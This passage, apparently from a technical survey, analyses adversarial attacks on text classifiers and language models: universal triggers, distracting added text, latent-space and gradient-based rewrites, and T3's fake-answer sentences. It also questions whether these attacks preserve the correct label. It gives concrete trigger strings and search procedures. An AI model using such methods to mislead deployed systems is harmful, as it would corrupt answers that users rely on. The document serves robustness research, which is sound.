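| Neutral | "nobody" | 84.6 → 0.5 | 83.0 → 13.6 |
| Contradiction | "joyously" | 86.3 → 73.3 | 85.2 → 60.7 |

The explanation lies largely in the training data, a set of sentence pairs called SNLI. People wrote its hypotheses to fit a requested label, and some words became associated with one label. Wallace and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction. The ranking also provided effective triggers without any search. Adding "tv" lowered one model's accuracy on entailed pairs to 1.45%, and adding "naked" lowered it to 3.77%. Models trained on the same data had learned the same associations, which would explain why the triggers transferred so well.

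For question answering, the trigger goes in front of the paragraph and contains an answer chosen by the attacker. To make a model answer "new york" to "where" questions, the search found the trigger "; : ' where new york may area where they". An attack counted as successful only if the model returned exactly the chosen answer. Against BiDAF, one of the models that Jia and Liang attacked, the triggers succeeded on 46.7% of "where" questions, 48.3% of "who" questions, 44.0% of "when" questions and 31.6% of "why" questions. Replacing only "new york" with "los angeles" in the "where" trigger raised its success rate to 49.2%, so much of the trigger's effect came from the surrounding words.

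The triggers transferred inconsistently here. On a version of BiDAF with different word vectors, the success rate of the "why" trigger rose to 49.7%, but that of the "who" trigger fell to 4.2%. Unlike in SNLI, word associations could not account for the triggers' success. Triggers built from words that often appear near the answers to a given type of question did only slightly better than the chosen answer alone.

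### Does the added text keep the label?

**Inference.** Wallace and colleagues count every changed prediction as an error, but a hypothesis with more in it is harder to entail. If a premise reports that a man is grilling, it entails "a man is cooking". It does not entail "a man is cooking and his sister took a photo last month", although nothing in the premise rules that out. The correct label has become neutral. The effect depends on the original label:

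| Original label | After adding a tautology | After adding a new factual claim |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | entailment | neutral, or contradiction if the claim conflicts with the premise |
| Neutral | neutral | neutral, or contradiction if the claim conflicts with the premise |
| Contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |

A contradicted hypothesis stays contradicted whatever claim is joined to it, because a statement with one false part is false. Contradiction is therefore the only label that a new claim is sure to preserve, and it is also the label on which Wallace and colleagues' triggers did the least damage. They explain this result differently, saying that models tend to answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words, and that a fixed trigger can't copy words from each premise. Both explanations may be right.

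Readable triggers are more likely to change the correct label. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the trigger "some black women taking the photo last month" lowered accuracy on entailed pairs to zero. Few premises in SNLI would entail a hypothesis containing that phrase, so the correct label is usually no longer entailment. A model that answers "neutral" is then right, though one that answers "contradiction" may be wrong.

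Single words are harder to judge. For example, "nobody a man is outside" is ungrammatical and makes no clear claim. It can naturally be read as a denial, and on that reading one model was not clearly wrong to relabel 99.43% of entailed pairs as contradictions. Adding "tv" gives better evidence of a fault, because that word denies nothing.

In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) measured how much a trigger's strength depends on reversing the claim's meaning. The fact-checking model they attacked classifies whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They searched for single words to put before the claim, and listed the three strongest triggers for each of the six ways of turning one label into another. Eight of these 18 triggers were negative words such as "nothing" and "nowhere".

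They then changed the search to also favour words that kept the claim's meaning, as scored by a second model trained to rate the similarity of two sentences. Only one negative word remained among the 18. The figures below are F1 scores computed from labels instead of words.

| Claims | No trigger | Ordinary triggers | Triggers that must also keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
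| Supported, pushed towards "refuted" | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.70 |

The attack that appeared most damaging lost almost three quarters of its effect. Some of the remaining loss of 0.24 may still come from texts whose true label changed, because a similarity score only roughly approximates a person's judgement.

Wallace and colleagues did not let their search use any word on a published list of sentiment words, because adding "amazing" to a negative review would be an easy way to change a classifier's output. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the same search with such words allowed. It returned "sucks lifeless lifeless", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%. A variant that favours readable phrases returned "irredeemably disgusting garbage". The paper counts each changed prediction as an error, but a review that first calls its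 subject disgusting garbage and then praises it has no obvious correct label.

The ban prevents this, and "zoning tapping fiennes" expresses no detectable opinion. But a ban on individual words can miss a tone created by several harmless words together. "I left before the end" would probably pass, and it might well change a lukewarm review from positive to negative. Song and colleagues used the same ban, and their search still produced "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". That phrase is grim but contains no opinion of a film, so most readers would probably keep the original label. Their human raters judged only whether the texts sounded natural. The ban is a sensible filter, but people would have to label the altered reviews to show that it is enough.

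Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the difficulty by not requiring the label to stay the same. They add an openly negative sentence, such as "You are lame.", and require only that the predicted sentiment not become more positive by more than 0.1. Google's service failed this test on 34.6% of tweets, and disagreement about the correct label cannot explain these failures.

**Question answering.** A string such as "where new york may area where they" contains no claim about the subject of the question, so it meets Jia and Liang's compatibility condition for distractors. Wallace and colleagues broke this condition in one test, where they cut each question down to its question word, such as "who?" or "where?". The attack then succeeded on every "who", "when" and "where" question. This is good evidence that the models look for an answer of the right type, but these inputs are not adversarial examples,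 because a bare "where?" has no single correct answer and "new york" is as good as any other place in the paragraph.

### Irrelevant text and large language models

The SNLI triggers worked because the victim models were trained on one dataset with strong word associations. Large language models are trained on far more varied text, but they can still do well on inference tests when much of the content is missing. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from MultiNLI pairs. GPT-4o kept 56% of its accuracy above chance and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%, compared with 72% for a RoBERTa model trained on the task. Some of that accuracy may come from sound inference from the remaining words, and some from having seen the test before. The newer models apparently rely on word associations less than RoBERTa did, but still use them.

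Most recent work on fixed additions tests models that solve problems, often with a number or a short text as the answer, so its results do not carry over directly to classifiers. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo, 2025) is an exception because its models answer "true" or "false". It adds one, two or four irrelevant sentences before a set of premises. These are tautologies, invented rules such as "All dresses are clothes", or encyclopedia facts such as the distance between two places in India.

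They argue that the additions are valid because deduction is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Irrelevant additions mainly affected systems in which a language model translates the text into formal logic for a theorem prover. Models that reasoned in ordinary language held up better, but their instructions warned that the text might contain irrelevant details, and two of their three worked examples included such details.

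The best-known attack of this kind is CatAttack, described in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o added text before or after mathematics problems, trying up to 20 versions of each, until DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer. This worked on 574 of 1,618 problems, and 114 of those 574 also produced a wrong answer from DeepSeek R1, a stronger model that reasons step by step. People then checked the successful rewrites. Only 60% still posed the original problem, and the model's answer was wrong in about 80% of those, so roughly half of the apparent successes were genuine.

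From these rewrites, Rajeev and colleagues picked three additions that would fit any problem: advice to save a fifth of one's earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" None of these changes the correct answer. They report that the additions increased errors by 300%. R1's error rate on 225 problems rose from 1.5%, which is only about three problems, to 4.5%.

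Even this comparison overstates the attack's effect. The 4.5% counts a problem if any of the three triggers led to a wrong answer, while the 1.5% is the error rate for the unaltered problem. As with people's scores under AddSent, keeping the worst of several attempts exaggerates the loss. Three attempts without a trigger could produce at least one error up to 4.4% of the time. Individually, the question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7, and the sentence about cats left it unchanged. Rajeev and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

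Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, dealt with chance much more carefully. They put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, random strings of letters, before exam questions. Such text can't contain a hint or a contradiction, so validity is not in doubt. They used ten such texts and asked each question 20 times with them and 20 times without, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. For each question i they computed

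Δᵢ = accuracy with the added text − accuracy without it

The mean of Δᵢ is the usual change in accuracy. The mean of its absolute value, which they call instability, also captures changes that cancel out. They report separately the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. From instability and the worst-tenth loss, they subtract an estimate of what random variation alone would produce. These are their results, in percentage points, on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects:

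| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Loss on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Average accuracy hardly changed for most models, but the added text corrected some answers and made others wrong. An attack success rate would not count the corrected answers.

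The affected questions differed from model to model, and the correlation between any two models' changes averaged zero. A text of this kind is therefore of little use to an attacker, who can't predict from the damage on one model which questions another will get wrong. When Zhang and colleagues told gpt-4.1 to reason step by step, its loss on the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

Randomly chosen real text can do more harm than invented words. Lee and colleagues, whose tailored distractors appeared in the previous section, also tested unrelated documents. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, these documents lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.4 to 72.0, but gpt-oss-120b's only from 78.2 to 75.3. That 2.9-point drop is close to the 2.1 points gpt-oss-120b lost on the same test in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

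The damage also depends on how the text is chosen. The standard procedure in *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) puts the most damaging of several irrelevant sentences before each factual question. A random sentence, or one fixed sentence for every question, produced the same pattern inside the model, but the damage shrank as the selection became less harsh.

A passage written to suit each problem does far more harm than a remark about cats. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate economics problems, adding to each problem a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not change the correct answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.3 points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Asking the models to explain their answers raised accuracy with and without the passage, but did not narrow the gap between the two.

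Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. Models that reason by default fell from 66.5% to 55.1% correct, and models with no reasoning mode fell from 44.3% to 30.4%. The difference between these losses is too small to be statistically reliable. However, the reasoning models lost about a sixth of their original correct answers, while the others lost almost a third.

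## Changing the vector that represents a sentence

An attack that changes the vector that represents a sentence replaces the whole sentence instead of adding to it. A model trained to write ordinary English produces the new sentence, which should therefore read more naturally than "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of a film review, but may not mean the same as the original.

### A generator and an inverter

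Zhao and colleagues built their attack on a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks with opposing aims. The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, and produces an example, such as a picture of a handwritten digit. The critic C gives every example a score. Training adjusts the critic to widen the following gap and the generator to narrow it:

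gap = average of C(x) over real examples x − average of C(G(z)) over random vectors z

If training goes well, almost any vector drawn this way produces a plausible example, so a search through these vectors should find few candidates that look like noise.

The generator runs in only one direction, from vector to example. To attack a particular example x, the attacker also needs to know which vector would produce it. Zhao and colleagues trained a second network for this, the inverter I, by minimising

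average of ‖G(I(x)) − x‖ over real examples + λ × average of L(z, I(G(z))) over random vectors

The first term is large if the generator can't rebuild x from the inverter's vector. The second starts from a random vector, generates an example, inverts it and measures how far the result is from the starting vector. This term keeps the inverter's output in the region where the generator has learned to produce plausible examples. For text, L is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and λ is 1.

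The attack then looks for

z* = the vector z̃ closest to I(x) for which f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x)

and the adversarial example is G(z*). The objective does not use the correct label y, so the attack also works on unlabelled data.

### The version for text

Training the generator through the critic's gradients requires an output that can change by small amounts, which words can't do. Zhao and colleagues therefore used an existing model, the adversarially regularised autoencoder, in which the critic scores lists of numbers instead of sentences. It has these parts:

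1. An encoder turns a sentence into a code of 300 numbers, and a decoder turns a code back into a sentence. Training raises the probability that the decoder assigns to the original words.
2. A generator turns 100 random numbers into a code.
3. A critic compares the codes of real sentences with those from the generator. Its scores train both the generator and the encoder, so the two sets of codes become hard to tell apart.

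Zhao and colleagues added an inverter, which turns the code of a real sentence into the 100 numbers from which the generator would rebuild that code. They trained the whole system on SNLI sentences of up to ten words. An attack encodes a hypothesis, inverts the code, shifts the resulting numbers, and runs the generator and decoder to get a new hypothesis, leaving the premise unchanged.

Every stage can lose information. If the inverter maps a sentence to the wrong vector, the search starts in the wrong region of the vector space. Zhao and colleagues found that adjusting the vector further after inversion improved the adversarial examples.

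### Two ways to search

The simpler method, iterative stochastic search, works outwards from the original vector.

1. It draws 100 random shifts with lengths between 0 and 0.01 and adds each to the vector.
2. It decodes the 100 shifted vectors and asks the classifier for the label of each sentence.
3. If no label differs from the original prediction, it moves on to lengths between 0.01 and 0.02, then 0.02 and 0.03, and so on.
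4. When at least one label differs, it returns the sentence whose vector is closest to the original.

At these settings, reaching a distance of 0.26 takes 26 rounds and 2,600 queries to the classifier for one sentence of at most ten words.

Hybrid shrinking search starts with a wide range instead. Suppose its upper limit is 1 and the closest successful sample lies at 0.6. The search then draws new samples between 0 and 0.6. If none of these changes the label, it concentrates its samples in the outer half, between 0.3 and 0.6. The distance of any closer success becomes the new upper limit. Once the range is narrower than 0.01, the method searches inwards through thin shells and stops after a set number of shells without a success. Zhao and colleagues report that it finds similar examples about four times faster.

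Both methods give only an upper limit on the smallest distance that would change the label. A hundred random samples cover a shell in 100 dimensions very thinly, so the search could easily miss a closer sentence that changes the label.

### Distance instead of a success rate

Zhao and colleagues report how far the search had to go, because a success rate is not very informative for an attack that widens its search until it succeeds. Even a perfect classifier would eventually be counted as wrong, since the search would reach a decoded sentence that deserves another label. They attacked three entailment classifiers on 1,260 test sentences. The simplest averages the word vectors. The second reads the words in order with an LSTM, a network with a form of memory. The third, TreeLSTM, also uses the grammatical structure.

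| Classifier | Accuracy | Average distance | Share of sentences on which it needed the largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word average | 62.0% | 0.12 | 15% |
| LSTM | 69.6% | 0.14 | 18% |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0% | 0.26 | 66% |

The search had to move further when the classifier was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this distance could be used to compare classifiers without labelled data. Their evidence is better for images than for text, because they found a strong correlation between distance and accuracy across 80 classifiers of digit images but tested only three text classifiers.

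Distance is also an awkward measure of robustness, because a greater distance isn't always a sign of a better classifier. A classifier that answers "neutral" to everything would never change its answer, so its distance would be infinite. A perfect classifier's distance would depend only on how far away the nearest sentence with a different correct label is. Distances from different autoencoders can't be compared either, because each latent space has its own scale.

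### Did the correct label survive?

In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the premise describes a man in jean shorts who is grilling. The original hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog", and all three classifiers correctly answered "contradiction".

| Classifier | New hypothesis | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | "The man is walking by the dog." | entailment |
| LSTM | "The person is walking a dog." | entailment |
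| TreeLSTM | "A man is winning a race." | neutral |

The first two answers are wrong on any reading, since nothing about grilling implies a dog. The third, from TreeLSTM, is wrong if the man in the race is the man at the grill, because the sentences then still contradict each other. If he may be someone else, "neutral" is correct. The new hypothesis no longer mentions walking or a dog, and if the original label still applies, this is mainly because almost any activity other than grilling would contradict the premise.

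Changing the hypothesis is more likely to change a neutral label. In another example, a man walks among large trees and the hypothesis is that he is lost in the woods, which may or may not be true. The LSTM's output changed to "contradiction" when the hypothesis became "The man is crying in the woods", which is clearly wrong. TreeLSTM's output also changed to "contradiction" for "The man is lost in a bed", which is probably right. The word-averaging classifier wrongly labeled the original hypothesis a contradiction, but correctly labeled "The man is lost at the woods" neutral. The search still counted that sentence as an adversarial example because the label had changed.

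Only three of these six examples show a clear error, and both TreeLSTM examples are among the other three, which are doubtful. The six are illustrations rather than a random sample, but we would expect this pattern if the search has to move further to change a better classifier's answer.

A pilot study by Zhao and colleagues fits this pattern. They showed people 20 sentence pairs with new hypotheses made to attack the LSTM and TreeLSTM, and collected four responses to each question. The hypotheses made against the LSTM scored 0.86 for grammaticality and 0.81 for similarity to the original, while those made against the TreeLSTM scored 0.78 and 0.58. They did not ask people whether the premise still entailed or contradicted the new hypothesis, so the study provides no direct evidence of validity. The scores are also rough because they come from only 20 pairs.

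Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a small enough shift keeps the example in the same class. They add that image attacks depend on the same assumption, since heavy noise can turn one digit into another. But unlike faint noise in an image, the shift in the text search can be as large as it takes to change the answer. Wang and colleagues, who developed CAT-Gen, later objected that sentences made this way drift from the input.

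Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues avoids the problem. They searched for English sentences that Google Translate handled badly, selecting those that contained two particular verbs when the German translation contained only one of them. The search found "People sitting in a living room eating", whose German translation left out the eating. It doesn't matter how far this sentence is from the original, because the test compares the translation with the new sentence. Testing a classifier in the same way would require someone to supply the correct label for every new sentence.

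### Following the classifier's gradient

Random sampling wastes most of its queries. With white-box access, an attacker can follow the classifier's gradient instead. Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Sentence Generation with Gradient-based Perturbation*, did this without a generative adversarial network. Their victim was a sentiment classifier for Yelp reviews, which first condensed each review into a vector of 512 numbers and then chose a label from that vector. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the review from the same vector. The attack takes a single step:

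new vector = z − ε × sign(gradient of the loss for the opposite label)

The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each number in the gradient, so every number in the vector moves by ε in the direction that favours the wrong label. The decoder then generates a review from the new vector. A larger ε fools the classifier more often and changes more of the text.

Hsieh and colleagues compared the decoded reviews with reviews from an older attack that replaces individual words. Online workers found the decoded reviews more readable, with a score of 0.63 against 0.37. The workers also judged the sentiment of 600 reviews made with ε = 0.02. Their answers matched the original label for only 46.6% of the decoded reviews and 45.9% of those with replaced words, while random guessing between positive and negative would match about half the time.

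This result undermines the attack as evidence that classifiers make errors. Hsieh and colleagues also sent the 600 reviews to Amazon's commercial sentiment service, whose accuracy fell from 77% on the original reviews to 61% on the altered ones. But the 61% is measured against the original labels, and people agreed with those labels less often than the service did. Some of the answers counted as mistakes must therefore be correct, because the sentiment of those reviews had changed.

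The design makes such changes likely because the classifier's vector represents sentiment, the gradient points towards the opposite sentiment, and the decoder has learned to write text that fits the vector. In one example, the description of a tyre shop's staff changes from "very friendly, knowledgeable, and incredibly helpful" to "not knowledgeable". Hsieh and colleagues list gradual control over the text's polarity as an advantage. That control would be useful in a program meant to rewrite reviews in another tone, but an adversarial attack should leave the sentiment unchanged.

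Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, applied the same single step to AG News, a set of news reports on four topics. They separated the encoder, a BERT network, from the victim, an LSTM classifier with 90% accuracy. While training the encoder and decoder, they trained a small classifier to predict the topic from the vector, so that reports on the same topic would have similar vectors.

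Their autoencoder lost the content of reports even before the attack changed anything. A report about American cyclists winning Olympic medals came back as one about Indian cricket, and a report about Burundi as one about Gaza. The first was still sport and the second still world news, so the labels remained correct even though the meaning had changed. This is acceptable in principle for topic classification, but the attack then tests the classifier on a new story and reveals little about how it handles the original.

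With ε = 0.05, the success rate depended heavily on the pair of topics, from zero for turning sport into business to 27.7% for turning sport into world news. Summed over the possible wrong topics, the rate was about 15% for world news stories and 33% for science and technology stories. No human annotators checked the labels. In one published success, the victim classifier moved a story about the market debut of Google's shares from business to science and technology, though either label might be reasonable.

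### Decoding a model's hidden states

When a single vector represents a whole text, the decoder has a lot to reconstruct. *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps one vector for each token instead. Its attack, T-PGD, uses a BERT network that the attacker has trained on the same task as the victim. BERT turns each token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The intermediate results are called hidden states.

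BERT also comes with a ready-made decoder. Its original training consists of guessing hidden words in a text, and its last component, the masked-language-model head, turns a hidden state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Earlier research had found that this head can recover a sentence from the middle layers too, even after further training on another task. T-PGD uses it as follows:

1. It hides one random word of the input and adds a little random noise to the token vectors.
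2. It runs the vectors through the first 7 to 11 layers, depending on the dataset, and decodes the hidden states into a text.
3. If the text is new and closer to the original than any earlier candidate, according to a separate similarity model, it asks the victim for a label.
4. If the label is wrong, the similarity is above a threshold and no word has been replaced with its antonym, the attack ends.
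5. Otherwise, it computes the gradient on the attacker's own BERT, moves the token vectors a small step and decodes again. The vectors may not leave a ball of fixed size around the originals.

After a single small step, the vectors usually still decode to the same words. The next step starts from the shifted vectors rather than from the decoded text, so small steps add up until a word changes. A second term in the gradient favours vectors from which the head can still reconstruct the input.

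Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on film reviews, natural language inference and news topics, using 1,000 correctly classified texts from each. Success rates against four victim models ranged from 93.6% to 99.3%, although the attack used only the victim's top label. Random noise of the same size as the gradient steps succeeded on only 47% to 57% of the film reviews, so the gradient accounts for much of the attack's success even though it comes from a different model. Training the attacker's BERT on other reviews lowered the success rate against one victim only slightly, from 97.0% to 93.3% with IMDb reviews and 96.4% with Amazon reviews.

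The attack needed an average of 211 queries per film review against XLNet, one of the victim models. A version with fewer steps needed about 90 queries and still succeeded on 89% of reviews. RoBERTa, another victim model, misclassified 45% of the examples made against BERT.

Three people then labelled 100 original and 100 altered film reviews, mixed together, without knowing which was which. They were 92% accurate on the originals and 68% accurate on T-PGD's texts. If 68% of all successful attacks on film reviews kept their label, the valid success rate would be about 65% instead of 94% to 97%, or slightly higher after allowing for readers' mistakes on ordinary reviews. T-PGD's result is much better than Hsieh and colleagues'. It is also better than that of BERT-Attack, a word-replacement method whose texts readers labelled with 48% accuracy.

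Part of the improvement comes from giving up many of the changes a sentence-level attack can make. The head decodes each position into one token, so T-PGD can't reorder a sentence or make it longer. It changed about 15% of the words in its attack on XLNet, and the results often resemble those of a word-level attack.

The term for reconstructing the input also matters. Without it, success on film reviews rose to between 99% and 100%, but average similarity to the original fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when BERT was the victim, and the number of added grammatical errors more than doubled. The last 3% of successes therefore came with a large loss of quality. Even with the term, when similarity was about 0.9, readers disagreed with the original label on almost a third of the texts.

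### Why nearby vectors can have different meanings

An autoencoder is trained to produce vectors from which its decoder can rebuild the words of a sentence. Two sentences with mostly the same words and structure can therefore have similar vectors even if they differ in one decisive word. When Zhao and colleagues shifted the vector of "A man playing an electric guitar on stage", the decoder produced sentences about a man playing an acoustic guitar, then an accordion and finally "playing with an elephant". A premise about an electric guitar would contradict even the acoustic guitar sentence, which is the smallest of these changes.

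Opposites such as "fast" and "slow" have similar vectors because they occur in the same contexts, so Yuan and colleagues had to filter out antonyms with a dictionary. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared methods for turning sentences into vectors and found that one of them, FastText, placed negated sentences closer to the originals than it placed sentences with slightly garbled wording. Other methods separated the two better, so the problem varies between vector spaces.

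Training can reduce the problem. *Segment-Level Diffusion* (2024) says that a small shift in a latent space for text should hardly affect the decoded text, and that passages with similar meanings should lie close together. Its training adds noise to both the text and the vectors to encourage this. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026), which is about reconstructing sentences from brain recordings, likewise requires a vector space in which vectors near the target decode to text with a similar meaning.

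Even an ideal space could not guarantee that a small move preserves the label. On a straight line from the vector of a positive review to the vector of a negative one, the decoded text must stop being positive at some point, and two vectors on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close. A small move is therefore sure to preserve the label only if the original vector is far enough from such a boundary, and the attacker doesn't know where the boundaries are. The classifier's own boundary is a poor guide, because a good classifier's boundary will be close to the true one. The better the classifier, the more often the nearest vector that changes its answer will also change the true label.

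An attacker can avoid much of this difficulty by using the vector search only to write an added sentence. T3 does this, and so do Song and colleagues when they search for readable triggers.

### Newer autoencoders and diffusion models

Autoencoders have improved greatly since 2017. SONAR, which was developed from a translation model with a billion parameters, reconstructs most sentences almost word for word. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) uses SONAR to attack models that take a picture and a question, such as what a girl might be using to eat her dessert, and mark the matching area of the picture. The attack is a direct successor to Zhao and colleagues' search, although its targets are not text classifiers.

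SPARTA encodes the question, draws 32 vectors around the result, decodes them into new questions and runs the victim on each. Reinforcement learning then shifts the centre and spread of the next draw towards the vectors that did the most damage, while a penalty grows with the square of the centre's distance from the original vector. Like Zhao and colleagues' search, the attack aims to fool the victim while staying close to the original vector, but it uses each round's results to choose the next draw and needs no gradients from the victim.

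An attack counted as successful if it reduced the match between the marked area and the correct one by at least 5% and an automatic check accepted the new question as a paraphrase. Across six models and two datasets, SPARTA succeeded on 28% to 53% of questions. A single ordinary paraphrase by a language model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded on 21% to 33%. This comparison favours SPARTA because it could choose the most damaging of many paraphrases. When Qwen3-32B could repeatedly revise its paraphrases using the victim model's score, it still did worse than SPARTA in eleven of the twelve tests.

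Unlike the rates for earlier attacks, these exclude paraphrases that a check judged invalid, but the check was unreliable. Zinkovich and colleagues labelled 310 pairs of questions from SPARTA and the rival attacks by hand, and only 67% of the pairs that the check accepted were valid paraphrases. The true success rates are therefore probably lower, but it is unclear how much lower SPARTA's own rates would be.

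Distance in SONAR's space can also reflect things other than meaning. One coordinate has a correlation of −0.956 with sentence length, so two sentences with the same meaning but different lengths will lie further apart than their meaning warrants. A penalty on distance will therefore favour paraphrases of the same length.

Diffusion models, which can also produce text from vectors, learn to turn random noise into data by removing the noise in many steps. An attacker can push each step towards data that the classifier mislabels. This works well on images, but has rarely been tried on text. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of fifty papers, found eighteen attacks on image classifiers and only one on text classifiers. That attack, by Qiu and colleagues in 2024, trains a diffusion model with one loss term that keeps the meaning close to the original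 and another that pushes a substitute classifier towards a wrong label. The survey gives no success rate for it and calls this line of research "essentially uncultivated".

The same survey lists three diffusion-based defences for text classifiers. *DiffuseDef* (2024) treats an attack as noise in the classifier's hidden states. It removes the noise step by step and averages several cleaned versions before choosing a label. This brings the hidden states of altered texts closer to those of the originals, which helps if the attack hasn't changed the text's correct label. If the attack has turned a positive review into a negative one, moving it back towards the original would produce the wrong label.

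## Searching a vector space for text to add

An attacker can search a latent space for a vector, decode it into a sentence and add that sentence to the input, leaving the original words unchanged. Drift in meaning during the search then does less damage, because a reader can still judge the original text. For example, if the decoder replaces a guitar with an elephant in the added sentence, the original sentence about the guitar is still there.

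Two attacks search a vector space for text to add. *T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2020) generates a new sentence for each review or question. Natural Universal Trigger Search, or NUTS (Song and colleagues), searches for a single phrase to put in front of every input. Both follow gradients, so they need white-box access to a model during the search.

### An autoencoder that follows the grammar

T3's autoencoder uses a dependency tree, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989", the verb "ended" is at the top, "Trump" and "series" are attached to it, and "the" is attached to "series".

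The encoder works up the tree, computing a vector for each word from the word itself and the sum of the vectors below it. The root vector at the top has 300 numbers and represents the whole sentence. The decoder works down the same tree, level by level. At each position, it uses the vector and chosen word from the position above, along with the grammatical relation between the two positions, to pick the word with the highest score. Wang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder on 500,000 Yelp reviews to reproduce the original words.

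The decoder receives the original sentence's tree along with the altered vector, so the new sentence should keep the original grammatical structure. The attack was much weaker with an ordinary autoencoder that reads and writes words in order. It lowered the exact match score of BiDAF, a 2017 question-answering model, from 60.0 to 51.3, while altering the root vector of the tree autoencoder lowered it to 29.3. The ordinary autoencoder was also worse at reproducing sentences, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the tree.

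### From a question to a fake answer

The main example uses a passage about the television series *Doctor Who*, which Jonathan Powell of the BBC suspended in 1989. The question is "Who ended the series in 1989?" and the attacker wants the model to answer "Donald Trump".

1. A program turns the question into a statement and inserts the fake answer. The result, "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989", is the seed sentence.
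2. The encoder turns the seed into a vector.
3. The search looks for a small change to the vector that makes the victim model choose the fake answer.
4. The decoder turns the changed vector into "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", while a switch in the decoder keeps the words "Donald Trump" fixed.
5. The attack adds this sentence to the end of the passage, and the model's answer changes from Jonathan Powell to Donald Trump.

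The attack's strength depends heavily on the seed sentence. When Wang and colleagues started from a random sentence, the F1 of a BERT model fell only from 88.6 to 74.4. Starting from the sentence that contained the model's original answer lowered it to 55.2, and starting from the question lowered it to 33.2. Jia and Liang's AddSent, which also builds its sentence from the question but uses no gradients, lowered it to 52.6. The vector search therefore needs a seed that already resembles an answer to work well. For sentiment classification, the attack can start from any sentence in the review, and it adds the new sentence at the front.

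Step 3 looks for the change d to the vector z that minimises

size of d + c × f(z + d), where f = max(highest score of any other label − score of the target label, −κ)

The scores are the victim's outputs before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose the target is a one-star rating, which scores 2, while the best other rating scores 5 and κ is 1. Then f is 3, and the search can lower it by raising the one-star score. Once that score leads by 1, f reaches its minimum of −1, and the search can improve only by making the change to the vector smaller. A larger c gives success more weight relative to closeness to the seed, and the attack tries different values of c and κ. For question answering, it adds two such terms, one for the start of the answer and one for the end.

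Gradient descent can't work directly on this loss, because the decoder picks a single word at each position. A tiny change in the vector usually leaves that choice unchanged, so the gradient is zero. During the search, T3 therefore replaces each choice with a weighted blend of all the words in the vocabulary:

weights = softmax(word scores ÷ τ)

The softmax takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. With only two words, scored 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 when τ is 1. When τ is 0.1, the first word has nearly all the weight. T3 lowers τ during the search, which moves the blend closer to a single word. It then picks single words for the final sentence.

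### Checking for contradictions

The seed "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989" contradicts the passage. T3 tries to remove the conflict by requiring that the added sentence share no words with the sentence that contains the answer. The search continues while they share a word, and the attack fails if the search runs out of steps. In the *Doctor Who* example, this rules out "in", "the" and "1989", all of which occur in the sentence about Powell. The decoded sentence is about 1988, so it is compatible with the correct answer.

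This rule is a poor test of compatibility, because "Donald Trump cancelled Doctor Who" shares no words with the sentence about Powell but still contradicts it. The published examples also don't follow the rule strictly. "Donald Trump networks regain a rating leads on american on 1985" shares "networks" with the sentence that gives the correct answer, NBC. The two are still compatible, because the added sentence is about 1985 and the question is about 1984. In AddSent, people instead read every added sentence, which is slower but tests compatibility directly.

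For reviews, T3 has no comparable check, and its search can use words that express an opinion. The classifier changed its label for one review from positive to negative after the attack added a garbled copy of one of the review's sentences to the start. The original sentence describes a place as "not very big" where people don't stay long, while the copy has "thieves very big" and people who don't "normally stay accusing". A reader would probably still call the review positive, but "thieves" and "accusing" do suggest the negative label the attacker wanted.

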